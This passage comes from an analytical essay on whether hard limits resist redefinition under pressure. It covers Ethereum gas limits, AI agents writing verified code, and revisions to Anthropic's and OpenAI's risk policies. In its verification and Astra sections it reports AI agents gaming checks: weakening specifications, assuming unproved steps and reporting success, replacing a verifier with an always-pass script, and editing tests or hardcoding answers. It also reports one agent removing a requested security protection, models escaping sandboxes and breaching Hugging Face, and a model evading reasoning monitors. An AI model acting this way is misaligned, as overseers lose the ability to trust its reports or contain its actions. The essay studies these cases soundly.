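per block. This is positive only if *p* exceeds one half. With everyone in favour, the limit can rise from 45 million to 60 million in about an hour, and with 55% in favour it takes about ten hours.

The cap on each step gives little protection against a large change, because the steps compound. At about 7,200 blocks a day, validators acting together could raise the limit more than a thousandfold in one day without breaking a rule. Their own computers would fail long before the limit rose that far, which is a better reason to expect restraint than the cap is.

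Users pressed for a higher limit because they wanted lower fees. Two well-known figures in the Ethereum community started a campaign called Pump The Gas to raise the limit from 30 million to 40 million (FXStreet, 2025). Validators moved it to 36 million in February 2025 and 45 million in July. On 25 November it reached 60 million, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update for 2026* (2026) calls this the first significant increase since 2021. The limit was still 60 million in late October 2026.

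Developers want to raise the limit much further. In February 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the development, aimed to raise it "toward and beyond 100M". In early May, Beiko (2026) reported in *Soldøgn Interop Recap* that contributors at a meeting of about 100 had agreed on 200 million as a credible level after the next upgrade, Glamsterdam.

As evidence about the hazard, teams measured how each version of the node software performed in its worst cases, and they worked on the slowest ones first. The upgrade also lets nodes process transactions in parallel and gives them more time to do so. To slow the growth of the state, it raises the gas charged for storing new data. If the limit is *G* and each new byte costs *c* gas, a block can add at most *G*/*c* bytes. If *G* rises from 60 million to 200 million, *c* must therefore rise by a factor of about 3.3 to keep the maximum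 growth per block unchanged.

The developers had planned to make *c* rise automatically with *G*, but Beiko reports that they chose a fixed price because an automatic one was too hard to test. They intend to revise the price in later upgrades. Meanwhile, validators can raise *G* whenever a majority agrees, so *G*, which loosens the limit, will be easier to change than *c*, which compensates for the loosening.

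Testers also found that the higher price would make a few existing projects vulnerable because they relied on the old prices (van der Wijden, *EIP-8037/EIP-8038 Glamsterdam*, 2026). On 22 October developers postponed a rehearsal of the upgrade on a test network, which included a trial of the 200 million limit (Chowdhary, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*, 2026). They later moved the rehearsal to 15 December and kept the new prices. In late November the main network still had no date for the upgrade (EconoTimes, *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, 2026).

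The Defiant points out that the upgrade will not enforce the 200 million figure, since validators set the limit. But validators run software that the developers write, and many keep its default settings. The developers may therefore effectively set the limit through their choice of default, just as a bank's modellers can decide how much risk fits under a VaR limit they have no power to raise.

The limit can also fall. In autumn 2016, attackers flooded Ethereum with operations that used little gas but took nodes a long time to process. Miners set the limit at the time, and they cut it by more than half after developers asked them to lower it. Developers later raised the amount of gas that those operations required.

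### Amendment rule, pressure or beneficiaries

| Limit | What it protects | How to loosen it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's 21 million coins | The value of existing coins | Hard fork | No change |
| Bitcoin's 1 MB block | People's ability to run a node | Hard fork, or a soft fork that changes what counts | Redefined as weight in 2017; blocks can reach nearly 4 MB |
| Ethereum's gas limit | Nodes' processing time and storage | More than half of validators | Doubled in 2025; developers aim for 200 million |

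The amendment rule fits this pattern well. Ethereum's gas limit and Bitcoin's block limit protect similar things, and high fees created pressure to loosen both. Ethereum's limit, which a simple majority could change, doubled within a year. Bitcoin's limit, which required a hard fork to raise, has never risen in its original form, and the extra capacity came through a change in definition that old nodes could not detect. The block limit therefore also supports the view that people who want to loosen a limit use the easiest way still open to them.

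Communities choose their amendment rules, however, which weakens the inference, because the rule and the outcome may both result from what the participants already wanted. Ethereum's founders expected capacity to grow with technology and gave validators an easy way to raise it. Many Bitcoin users value a currency whose rules hardly ever change. Even with Ethereum's procedure, Bitcoin's miners might have left the limit alone for fear of driving those users away.

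Bitcoin owners' interests explain why the supply cap has lasted at least as well as the strict amendment rule does. Most people who run Bitcoin nodes presumably own bitcoins, so a higher cap would dilute the holdings of the people who would have to install it. Pressure to loosen the cap has so far been weak and has come from a small group. Because few powerful people want to loosen it, its survival is little evidence of whether a strict amendment rule can withstand strong pressure. A harder test may come as further halvings reduce miners' income, if fees do not make up the difference.

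Raising a block limit spreads the benefits and costs differently. Users gain from lower fees, while people who run nodes on modest computers bear much of the cost. Ethereum's validators also run nodes and share that cost, but a company with thousands of validators can afford better hardware more easily than someone with one machine at home. A majority of validators can therefore approve a limit that drives out some of the people the limit is meant to protect.

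Three cases cannot separate three explanations, particularly when two of the cases come from the same blockchain. The limits rank in the same order by how easy they are to loosen and by how far they have moved, but two rankings of three items would match by chance one time in six. Even that overstates the evidence, since the block limit ranks as easier to loosen than the cap only because of a soft fork that few people had thought possible before developers designed it. Bitcoin and Ethereum are also the two most valuable survivors among thousands of blockchains, and the limits on the failed ones may have changed in quite different ways.

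## What AI agents do when a proof checker decides whether their work passes

AI agents that write software together with proofs give a more direct test than banks or blockchains. A program checks each proof, and the agent succeeds only if the proof passes. Researchers can repeat the exercise thousands of times and count the uneventful attempts as well as the bad ones. They can also decide beforehand whether the agent may change the specification, which they could not do at Alaska Airlines or JPMorgan Chase.

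### Code that comes with a proof

Programmers usually run their code on some test inputs and hope that it works on the rest. In verified programming, they describe in a formal language what the program must do, and a verifier checks a proof that it does so for every permitted input. The description has two main parts. The *precondition* *P* defines which inputs the program has to handle, and the *postcondition* *Q* defines what must be true of the output. If the program turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), the verifier checks that

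for every *x*, if *P*(*x*) is true, then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true

For a program that finds the largest number in a list, *P* might require that the list is not empty. *Q* might require that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it.

This condition can hold trivially. If *Q* leaves out the second requirement, a program that always returns an enormous number will pass. If no input meets *P*, any program will pass. Most verifiers also let programmers mark some facts as assumptions, because a verifier cannot prove everything about hardware or outside software. The postcondition corresponds to the safety specification, the precondition to the scope, and the assumptions to the world model. An agent that can edit all three can therefore widen the envelope in much the same ways as the warehouse operator.

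An agent may write a wrong specification because it misunderstands the task, which could happen even without pressure to pass the proof checker. It may also fail to prove the right statement and substitute an easier one. Only the second case supports the view that pressure to pass changes how the safety limit is defined.

### When agents can change the specification

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives the clearest example of pressure to pass a proof checker. The researchers trained language models to write proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Few verified Rust programs exist, so they had a model generate millions of programs with specifications and proofs, then trained the next model on those that Verus accepted.

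Some models, especially smaller ones, produced proofs that passed without establishing what they were supposed to. Most often, the models changed the specification, for instance by turning a statement they had to prove into one they could take for granted. Other proofs relied on extra assumptions or on a gap in how Verus treated programs that never finish.

The researchers add that without a filter, a model tends to cheat more and more as training continues. They give no figures, but simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a share *c* of attempts cheat and always pass, while a share *h* of honest attempts pass. The share of cheats among the accepted attempts is then

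*c*/(*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*)

In the first round, about 22% of the distinct programs ended up verified. If honest attempts pass at that rate (*h* = 22%), and one attempt in a hundred cheats and always passes, cheats make up 4% of the accepted proofs. If each new model reproduces the mixture it learned from, that share rises to 17% after the second round and 49% after the third. Real training does not reproduce the mixture so exactly, but the process resembles definition drift because each model learns from whatever passed the verifier in the previous round, much as Alaska Airlines based each greasing interval on the one before.

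The researchers' filter rejects a proof if the model has changed any function's specification or added assumptions. Verus's developers closed the remaining gap by requiring a proof that every loop ends. With these safeguards, the models still learned to write real proofs. On 560 tasks from large software systems, with up to 600 attempts at each, training raised the success rate from 19% to 49%.

Stronger models also change what they have to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the German security company secunet in which agents running GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote encryption and network software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. In the first version of one encryption module, the agent could not prove some of the required steps, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success, but a human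 reviewer noticed.

The project then added a rule against this to the agent's written instructions. The agent stopped making such assumptions but excluded code from the proof in many places. Philipp could not ban all exclusions because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so he relied on the written rule and human review.

People who expect definition drift would predict this, since closing one route made another more attractive. Philipp concludes that "an agent games a weak check", but this is a single project, and he does not report how often the agent did either thing.

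Similar behaviour occurs when language models write proofs in plain language. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, built a system in which other language models check these proofs. They found that models sometimes altered the problem, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. The checkers now compare the problem word by word with the original. This evidence is weaker because the paper gives no rate and a language model is easier to mislead than a formal verifier.

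### Wrong specifications without any pressure

An agent can also write a specification that lets bad code through even when it has nothing to gain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models received each problem with one of its programs, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification for checking it. A faulty program should fail a specification that is faithful to the problem.

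| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications the verifier could read, for 903 faulty programs | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Faulty programs that passed | 83 | 33 | 69 |
| Passed because the specification copied the fault | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Passed because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Correct programs that passed, out of 500 | 73 | 126 | 78 |

The models had one attempt, did not see the verifier's result, and received no reward for passing, so these are errors. The more common error was describing what the program did instead of what the problem asked for. The division between copied faults and weak specifications is approximate, because Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically and their labels agreed only moderately with human judgement.

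The errors make a pass much less informative. Of the 156 programs that passed with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 83 were faulty, compared with 33 of the 159 that passed with GPT-5.5's. The collection had almost two faulty programs for every correct one, so the share of passing programs that are faulty would probably be lower in a typical software project.

This kind of error becomes more likely to let a faulty program through if someone repeats the procedure until the program passes. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications let through about 9% of the faulty programs on the first attempt. If every further attempt had the same independent chance, a faulty program would pass within ten attempts 62% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some faults are easier to miss than others, but it would still rise with each attempt.

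Wang and colleagues also tested a revision procedure in which the model saw the verifier's response and a second model decided when to stop, even if the program had failed. For faulty programs, this raised the number of faithful specifications from 676 to 799 out of 2,709 across the three models. But GPT-5.5 did best after its first revision and then got slightly worse. The researchers suggest that continued revision can make a specification fit the faulty program more closely.

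In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between passing the verifier and proving something useful. They reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 simple tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition tied to the separate specification. Another 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked such things as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right. On two other sets of tasks, the shares tied to the specification were 2.7% and 2.3%.

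The model's programs had the same form as the example in its instructions, which also had no postcondition, so they do not show that the model emptied the specification in order to pass. Vempaty and colleagues warn that this prompt design may explain the gap, and that their comparison cannot separate the prompt's effect from that of the model's ability or other features of the method. Their check is also crude, because it rejects a meaningful postcondition that does not mention the separate specification and would accept one that mentions a condition that is always true.

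Of the 1,640 attempts, 92.6% still passed the ordinary tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set. A customer who took "verified" to mean "correct" would draw the wrong conclusion from the 99.1% figure, but that figure is not evidence of pressure.

Vempaty and colleagues' own method is harder to classify. It was supposed to tie every postcondition to a separate specification, and it sent failed proofs back for repair. In an internal audit, about 27% of the components that had passed the verifier lacked this link. The repair process may have favoured postconditions that were easy to prove, or the model may have misunderstood the convention. The researchers say they would need the original records to confirm the 27%.

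They then made the link compulsory. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) failed hidden tests in one evaluation, as did 229 of 1,545 (15%) in another. Incomplete specifications are one likely cause, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible.

In Philipp's project, two errors remained after the verifier had accepted every proof. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, which comes in several sizes. The agent encoded two bits in each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The code passed the official tests for that size, and only the tests for larger sizes revealed the mistake. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. For this module, the verifier had proved that the code would not overflow or read outside its memory, but not that it followed the standard.

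The other error was in software for secure remote login. The agent swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. When the software communicated with an independently written program, the connection started normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified the order of the inputs, so no proof depended on it. The correct order would have passed the proof checker just as easily, so the agent gained nothing from either mistake.

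### What happens when the specification is locked

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could prove properties of real system designs, such as a database's rules for handling simultaneous transactions. Agents could write their own intermediate steps, but they could not edit the specification or add assumptions. A proof counted only if every step it relied on also had a proof. For the final check, the researchers copied only the agent's proof file into a clean environment with the original specification and verifier. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties in at least one of three runs.

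Some agents still tried to cheat. One added an assumption from which anything follows, another relied on a step it had not proved, and a third replaced its local copy of the verifier with a script that always reported success. Without the safeguards, any of these could have looked like a valid proof.

Most of the 2,068 failed attempts across all the models were honest failures. In 1,455 of them the proof was incomplete, and in another 537 the agent handed the whole problem to an automatic solver, which could not solve it. Only 15 final submissions broke the rules that protected the task. Agents could run the official check before submitting, so they may have tried more violations and dropped them when the check rejected them. Defenders of a hard constraint would expect roughly this pattern.

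Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Vero*. They translated 43 software repositories into Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, and fixed 2,705 specifications in advance. The agents wrote both the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 of the 43 repositories within a 90-minute limit and met 87.3% of the individual specifications.

The grader copied into a fresh version of the repository only the parts that the agent was allowed to write, so any change to a specification disappeared. It then rejected proofs that relied on unapproved assumptions, which happened in 368 (1.7%) of 21,640 results across all agents and both versions of the task. Most of these proofs used a standard Lean feature that computes an answer instead of proving it in the way the grader required. They were not attempts to deceive, and at least some of the claims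 were true.

A more serious problem appeared while Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark. One agent had to write a program that finds the shortest route through a network. For the proof, it defined the program's answer as whatever the specification counted as correct, and it made the program run a separate, ordinary algorithm instead. The proof was therefore true by definition but did not apply to the algorithm that users would run.

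That algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks in a test, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the trick. The proof would still have passed if the algorithm had been wrong. Ye and colleagues concluded that stricter specifications would not help, and changed the grader to reject this arrangement. The agent had bypassed the verifier without changing the specification, which breaks one of the premises of the induction argument.

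Agents can also take advantage of requirements that a locked specification leaves out, such as a limit on running time. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original code uses an efficient but complicated method, and agents proved only 12 of its 19 specifications when they had to verify that code. When they could write their own code, three of the four agent configurations submitted a program that tries every possible assignment, and they proved all 19. With ten workers, the program has about 3.6 million assignments to check. With 20, it has about 2.4 billion billion, too many to finish in practice.

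Ye and colleagues regard the agents' behaviour as correct because the specifications did not mention speed. The specifications had never covered everything a user would need, and no one changed them, but the pressure to produce a provable program made that gap matter. Across five such cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications with their own code but only 201 with the original code.

### A legitimate way to challenge the specification

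A locked specification may contain mistakes that make the task impossible. An agent that cannot challenge such a specification can only fail or cheat.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) studies agents whose work must pass software tests instead of a proof checker. It builds on earlier experiments in which researchers altered tests to contradict the task description. Agents commonly changed the tests or wrote the expected answers into the program instead of reporting the contradiction. In one case, an agent removed a security protection that the task had explicitly asked it to keep, then reported that all tests had passed.

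Ye and colleagues gave agents another option, which they call an audit. An agent can submit a machine-checked proof that something is wrong with the benchmark itself. When it has to write the code, it can prove that no program could meet a particular specification *S*:

there is no program *f* for which *S*(*f*) is true

The agent can also prove that several specifications contradict each other, even though a program could meet any one alone. When the benchmark supplies the code, the agent can prove that the code does not meet the specifications. A person then compares the claim with the original software and decides what to change.

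One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required the program to accept the equals sign as valid padding, while another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order, which includes the equals sign. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but an agent running GPT-5.5 proved that the two specifications contradicted each other. Ye and colleagues then exempted the equals sign from the second specification.

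During development, the audit led to the repair of 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories. The agents' own proofs established 34 of the defects. For the other four, the researchers had to reconstruct three proofs and repeat one calculation. Most of the defects were mistranslations from the original software or missing conditions. For example, one rule about combining two sequences was missing the condition that they have the same length.

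Human judgement was still needed because repairs can also be wrong. The researchers' first correction to one group of specifications still failed for extremely long inputs, and a second AI auditor rejected it. After the final repair, the researchers proved that the original code met all seven corrected specifications in that repository, rather than only checking that the old objection no longer worked.

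Two agents took part in the audit. One found 33 of the 38 defects, the other found 30, and 25 were common to both. If they had searched independently, a standard estimate of the total would be

33 × 30/25 ≈ 40

which would leave about two undiscovered. Language models tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also covers only defects that an agent can prove in this way.

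Cheng and colleagues similarly let an agent succeed by finding a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the system violates the property. While preparing their tasks, they found 46 problems in the specifications, of which 35 have been fixed. In one case, an agent found that MongoDB's specification let a single transaction read data as of two different times. Earlier checks had missed this because they modelled only one of the servers that direct transactions. Nine final submissions wrongly claimed counterexamples, but a machine can check such claims, so false ones take little effort to reject.

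Biyani and Dvijotham look for contradictions between the task description and the tests before the agent starts work. One model writes a formal version of the description without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method proved a conflict in 51.1% of the deliberately contradictory tasks and wrongly cleared 8.1%. A language model that only gave its opinion wrongly cleared 39.8%. The researchers reviewed 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 to be faithful to the original task and tests. The other eight show that a proof of conflict also depends on its definitions.

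The audit sets a higher standard than most of the amendment rules in aviation and banking. It names the required evidence in advance, and that evidence must concern the specification itself rather than the benefit of changing it. Someone other than the agent decides. A specification does not qualify for change merely because it is difficult or expensive to meet, so the warehouse operator could not use this route to loosen the 3-metre limit. Neither group compared agents with and without such a route, so it is unknown whether having one reduces cheating.

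The researchers who control these specifications also gain nothing when an agent passes and, if anything, want a difficult benchmark. A company that sold verified software would have a reason to accept weak complaints, but these experiments do not test how such a company would behave.

Another limitation is that the audit finds specifications that are impossible to meet, but not ones that are too easy. An agent that meets a weak specification has passed and has no reason to report it. All three repairs that Ye and colleagues describe in detail reduced what a program had to do. Those changes were justified, but a review based only on reports of excessive strictness has the same bias as one based on operators' complaints. The researchers acknowledge that the audit cannot show a specification is complete, so they also review each one by hand.

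Tests can help find weak specifications. Vempaty and colleagues used a method that turns a postcondition into a small program and checks that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. They applied this, along with a check of the preconditions, to 1,316 programs that had already passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) also passed the checks on their specifications.

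## AI developers' own risk thresholds under pressure

Since 2023, AI developers have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company must do before it trains or releases a model that has them. Staff apply these policies by judgement, and no verifier enforces them, so they cannot show whether a hard constraint stops drift toward danger in operation. They can only test whether the drift moves into how the limit is defined. They are a severe test of that, because the company that the limit binds also writes it, decides whether a model has reached it, and can change it.

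### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

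Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

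Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a log of the changes since 2023.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; the ability to replicate autonomously now led to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
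| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Trustees may demand outside review of risk reports |
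| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold now requires a model to replace a leading specialist, not just help significantly | The same threshold now covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, not only far beyond it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes steady progress; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Anthropic's change to its evaluation interval resembles the way NASA accepted O-ring damage after it had occurred. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of versions (2026) that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. This led Anthropic to double the interval in the next version. It gave a safety reason, that rushing made the tests worse, but the extension was far larger than the overrun of about 3%.

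The May 2025 change came the same month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The company argued that the main danger at that level was many people misusing the model, not a few employees stealing it. That argument also concerns the hazard, but the standard still became easier to meet just as it took effect.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's previous *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

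In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover publicly released models and some that only its own staff use, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay, but in narrower circumstances. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

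Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. If every company had followed the old rule, each would have kept its strict safeguards until someone showed that a rival was careless. The new rule requires evidence that rivals are careful before any company must do more, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are.

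### The case for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no single company could meet the requirements for the highest levels. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

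Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, and it also considered defining them in a way that made compliance easy. That would have been a clear case of definition drift. The company rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, and openly withdrew the commitment instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thought Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the security requirements for those thresholds in that time would have meant pausing development, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted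 to remove the pressure.

This is unusually direct evidence for the view that pressure moves into how the limit is defined. Keeping to the limit would have meant losing years of development, and an insider felt that pressure when judging whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky was arguing for the rewrite, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, but his admission was also unflattering to his employer.

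On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage despite finding that the model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold, along with the requirement to make a full case that the company had dealt with the risks. An Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes recalled staff discussing something like this rewrite in January 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6.

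Karnofsky also believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have built the filters that made it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He concludes that a company works hardest toward a target that is ambitious but achievable.

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's policy change, then came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

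### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but he still holds that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" people had relied on. In his view, this is true even if the law and the policy's own wording allowed the revision, because Anthropic had benefited from the belief that it would not make one.

His evidence is what employees told outsiders. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, added that the company had used its commitments to recruit people worried about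 safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones.

Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is a fair reading, since the policy always allowed revision, but it means that even clearly stated lines could move. A clear limit with a weak amendment rule can mislead people more than a vague one. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, went further and said that the company's early statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they proved to be, and that this deserved criticism.

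Not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that people who break promises should answer for it. The dispute is more about whether any later commitment can be trusted than about whether the revision was sensible. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions rather than commitments.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without a threshold that triggers a halt, danger could rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. This worry is closer to Rasmussen's.

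### A definition that several promises depend on

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0. In February, a model would cross the threshold if it compressed two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April, the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. The July version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly explain much of the increase.

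Suppose that progress has normally been equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the baseline in Anthropic's own example. Other sources of progress then slow, so that people working without AI would manage only a threefold increase, but AI brings it back to ninefold. Because 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI. Under version 3.4, this would not cross the threshold unless the models could also replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

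Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. This reason concerns the hazard itself, and the company acknowledges that the idea has been hard to put into a usable form. But the definition now also determines when other commitments apply. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold, and both promises to delay apply only to such models, as does the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Narrowing the definition therefore narrows all of these commitments without changing their wording, much as a new risk model loosened the limits on JPMorgan's traders.

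Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company. Anthropic must publish every new version of the policy by the day it takes effect. Nobody outside the company's structure can veto a change, and the policy does not require any specific evidence for one.

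### What OpenAI required of a "Critical" model

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI declared that a model had reached its highest threshold. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards, from low to critical. The company could release a model only if the score was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or below.

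The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. Safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development and before release.

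For a Critical model, the framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

The standard for release therefore existed in advance, but only as a general phrase. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards suffice, and OpenAI's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee.

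### How OpenAI handled Astra

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. While OpenAI was dealing with that breach, its tests of a different, unreleased model, Astra, produced the first sign that a model might be Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
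| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face breach; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for rating the model Critical was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, it found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI applied a definition of Critical whose wording had barely changed since April 2025, rather than redefining the threshold when a valuable model reached it.

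OpenAI's pause in developing Astra covered only activities that fell short of the new security rules, and smaller training runs continued (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This may have complied with the framework, since on 7 August the company had only failed to rule out the Critical level and was already introducing stricter controls. Its announcements do not give a date by which it had specified the standards the framework required, so they do not show whether development ever continued without those standards.

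The new safeguards took money and time. OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet and began to monitor all of Astra's work with software tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. At release, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

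Some measurements supported the decision to release Astra. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the models' own refusals, before any outer filters. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face breach. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did.

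Another result pointed the other way. One safeguard monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI apparently had no minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model (these announcements named none), so it weighed this result against the others.

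The concrete standard thus took shape after the model had begun to look Critical. On 18 August OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were by then approaching or reaching the thresholds. The company had expected to make the revision before they did. It settled the main safeguards before formally rating Astra on 1 September, but announced the rating and the finding that the safeguards sufficed on the same day.

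### Were these revisions justified?

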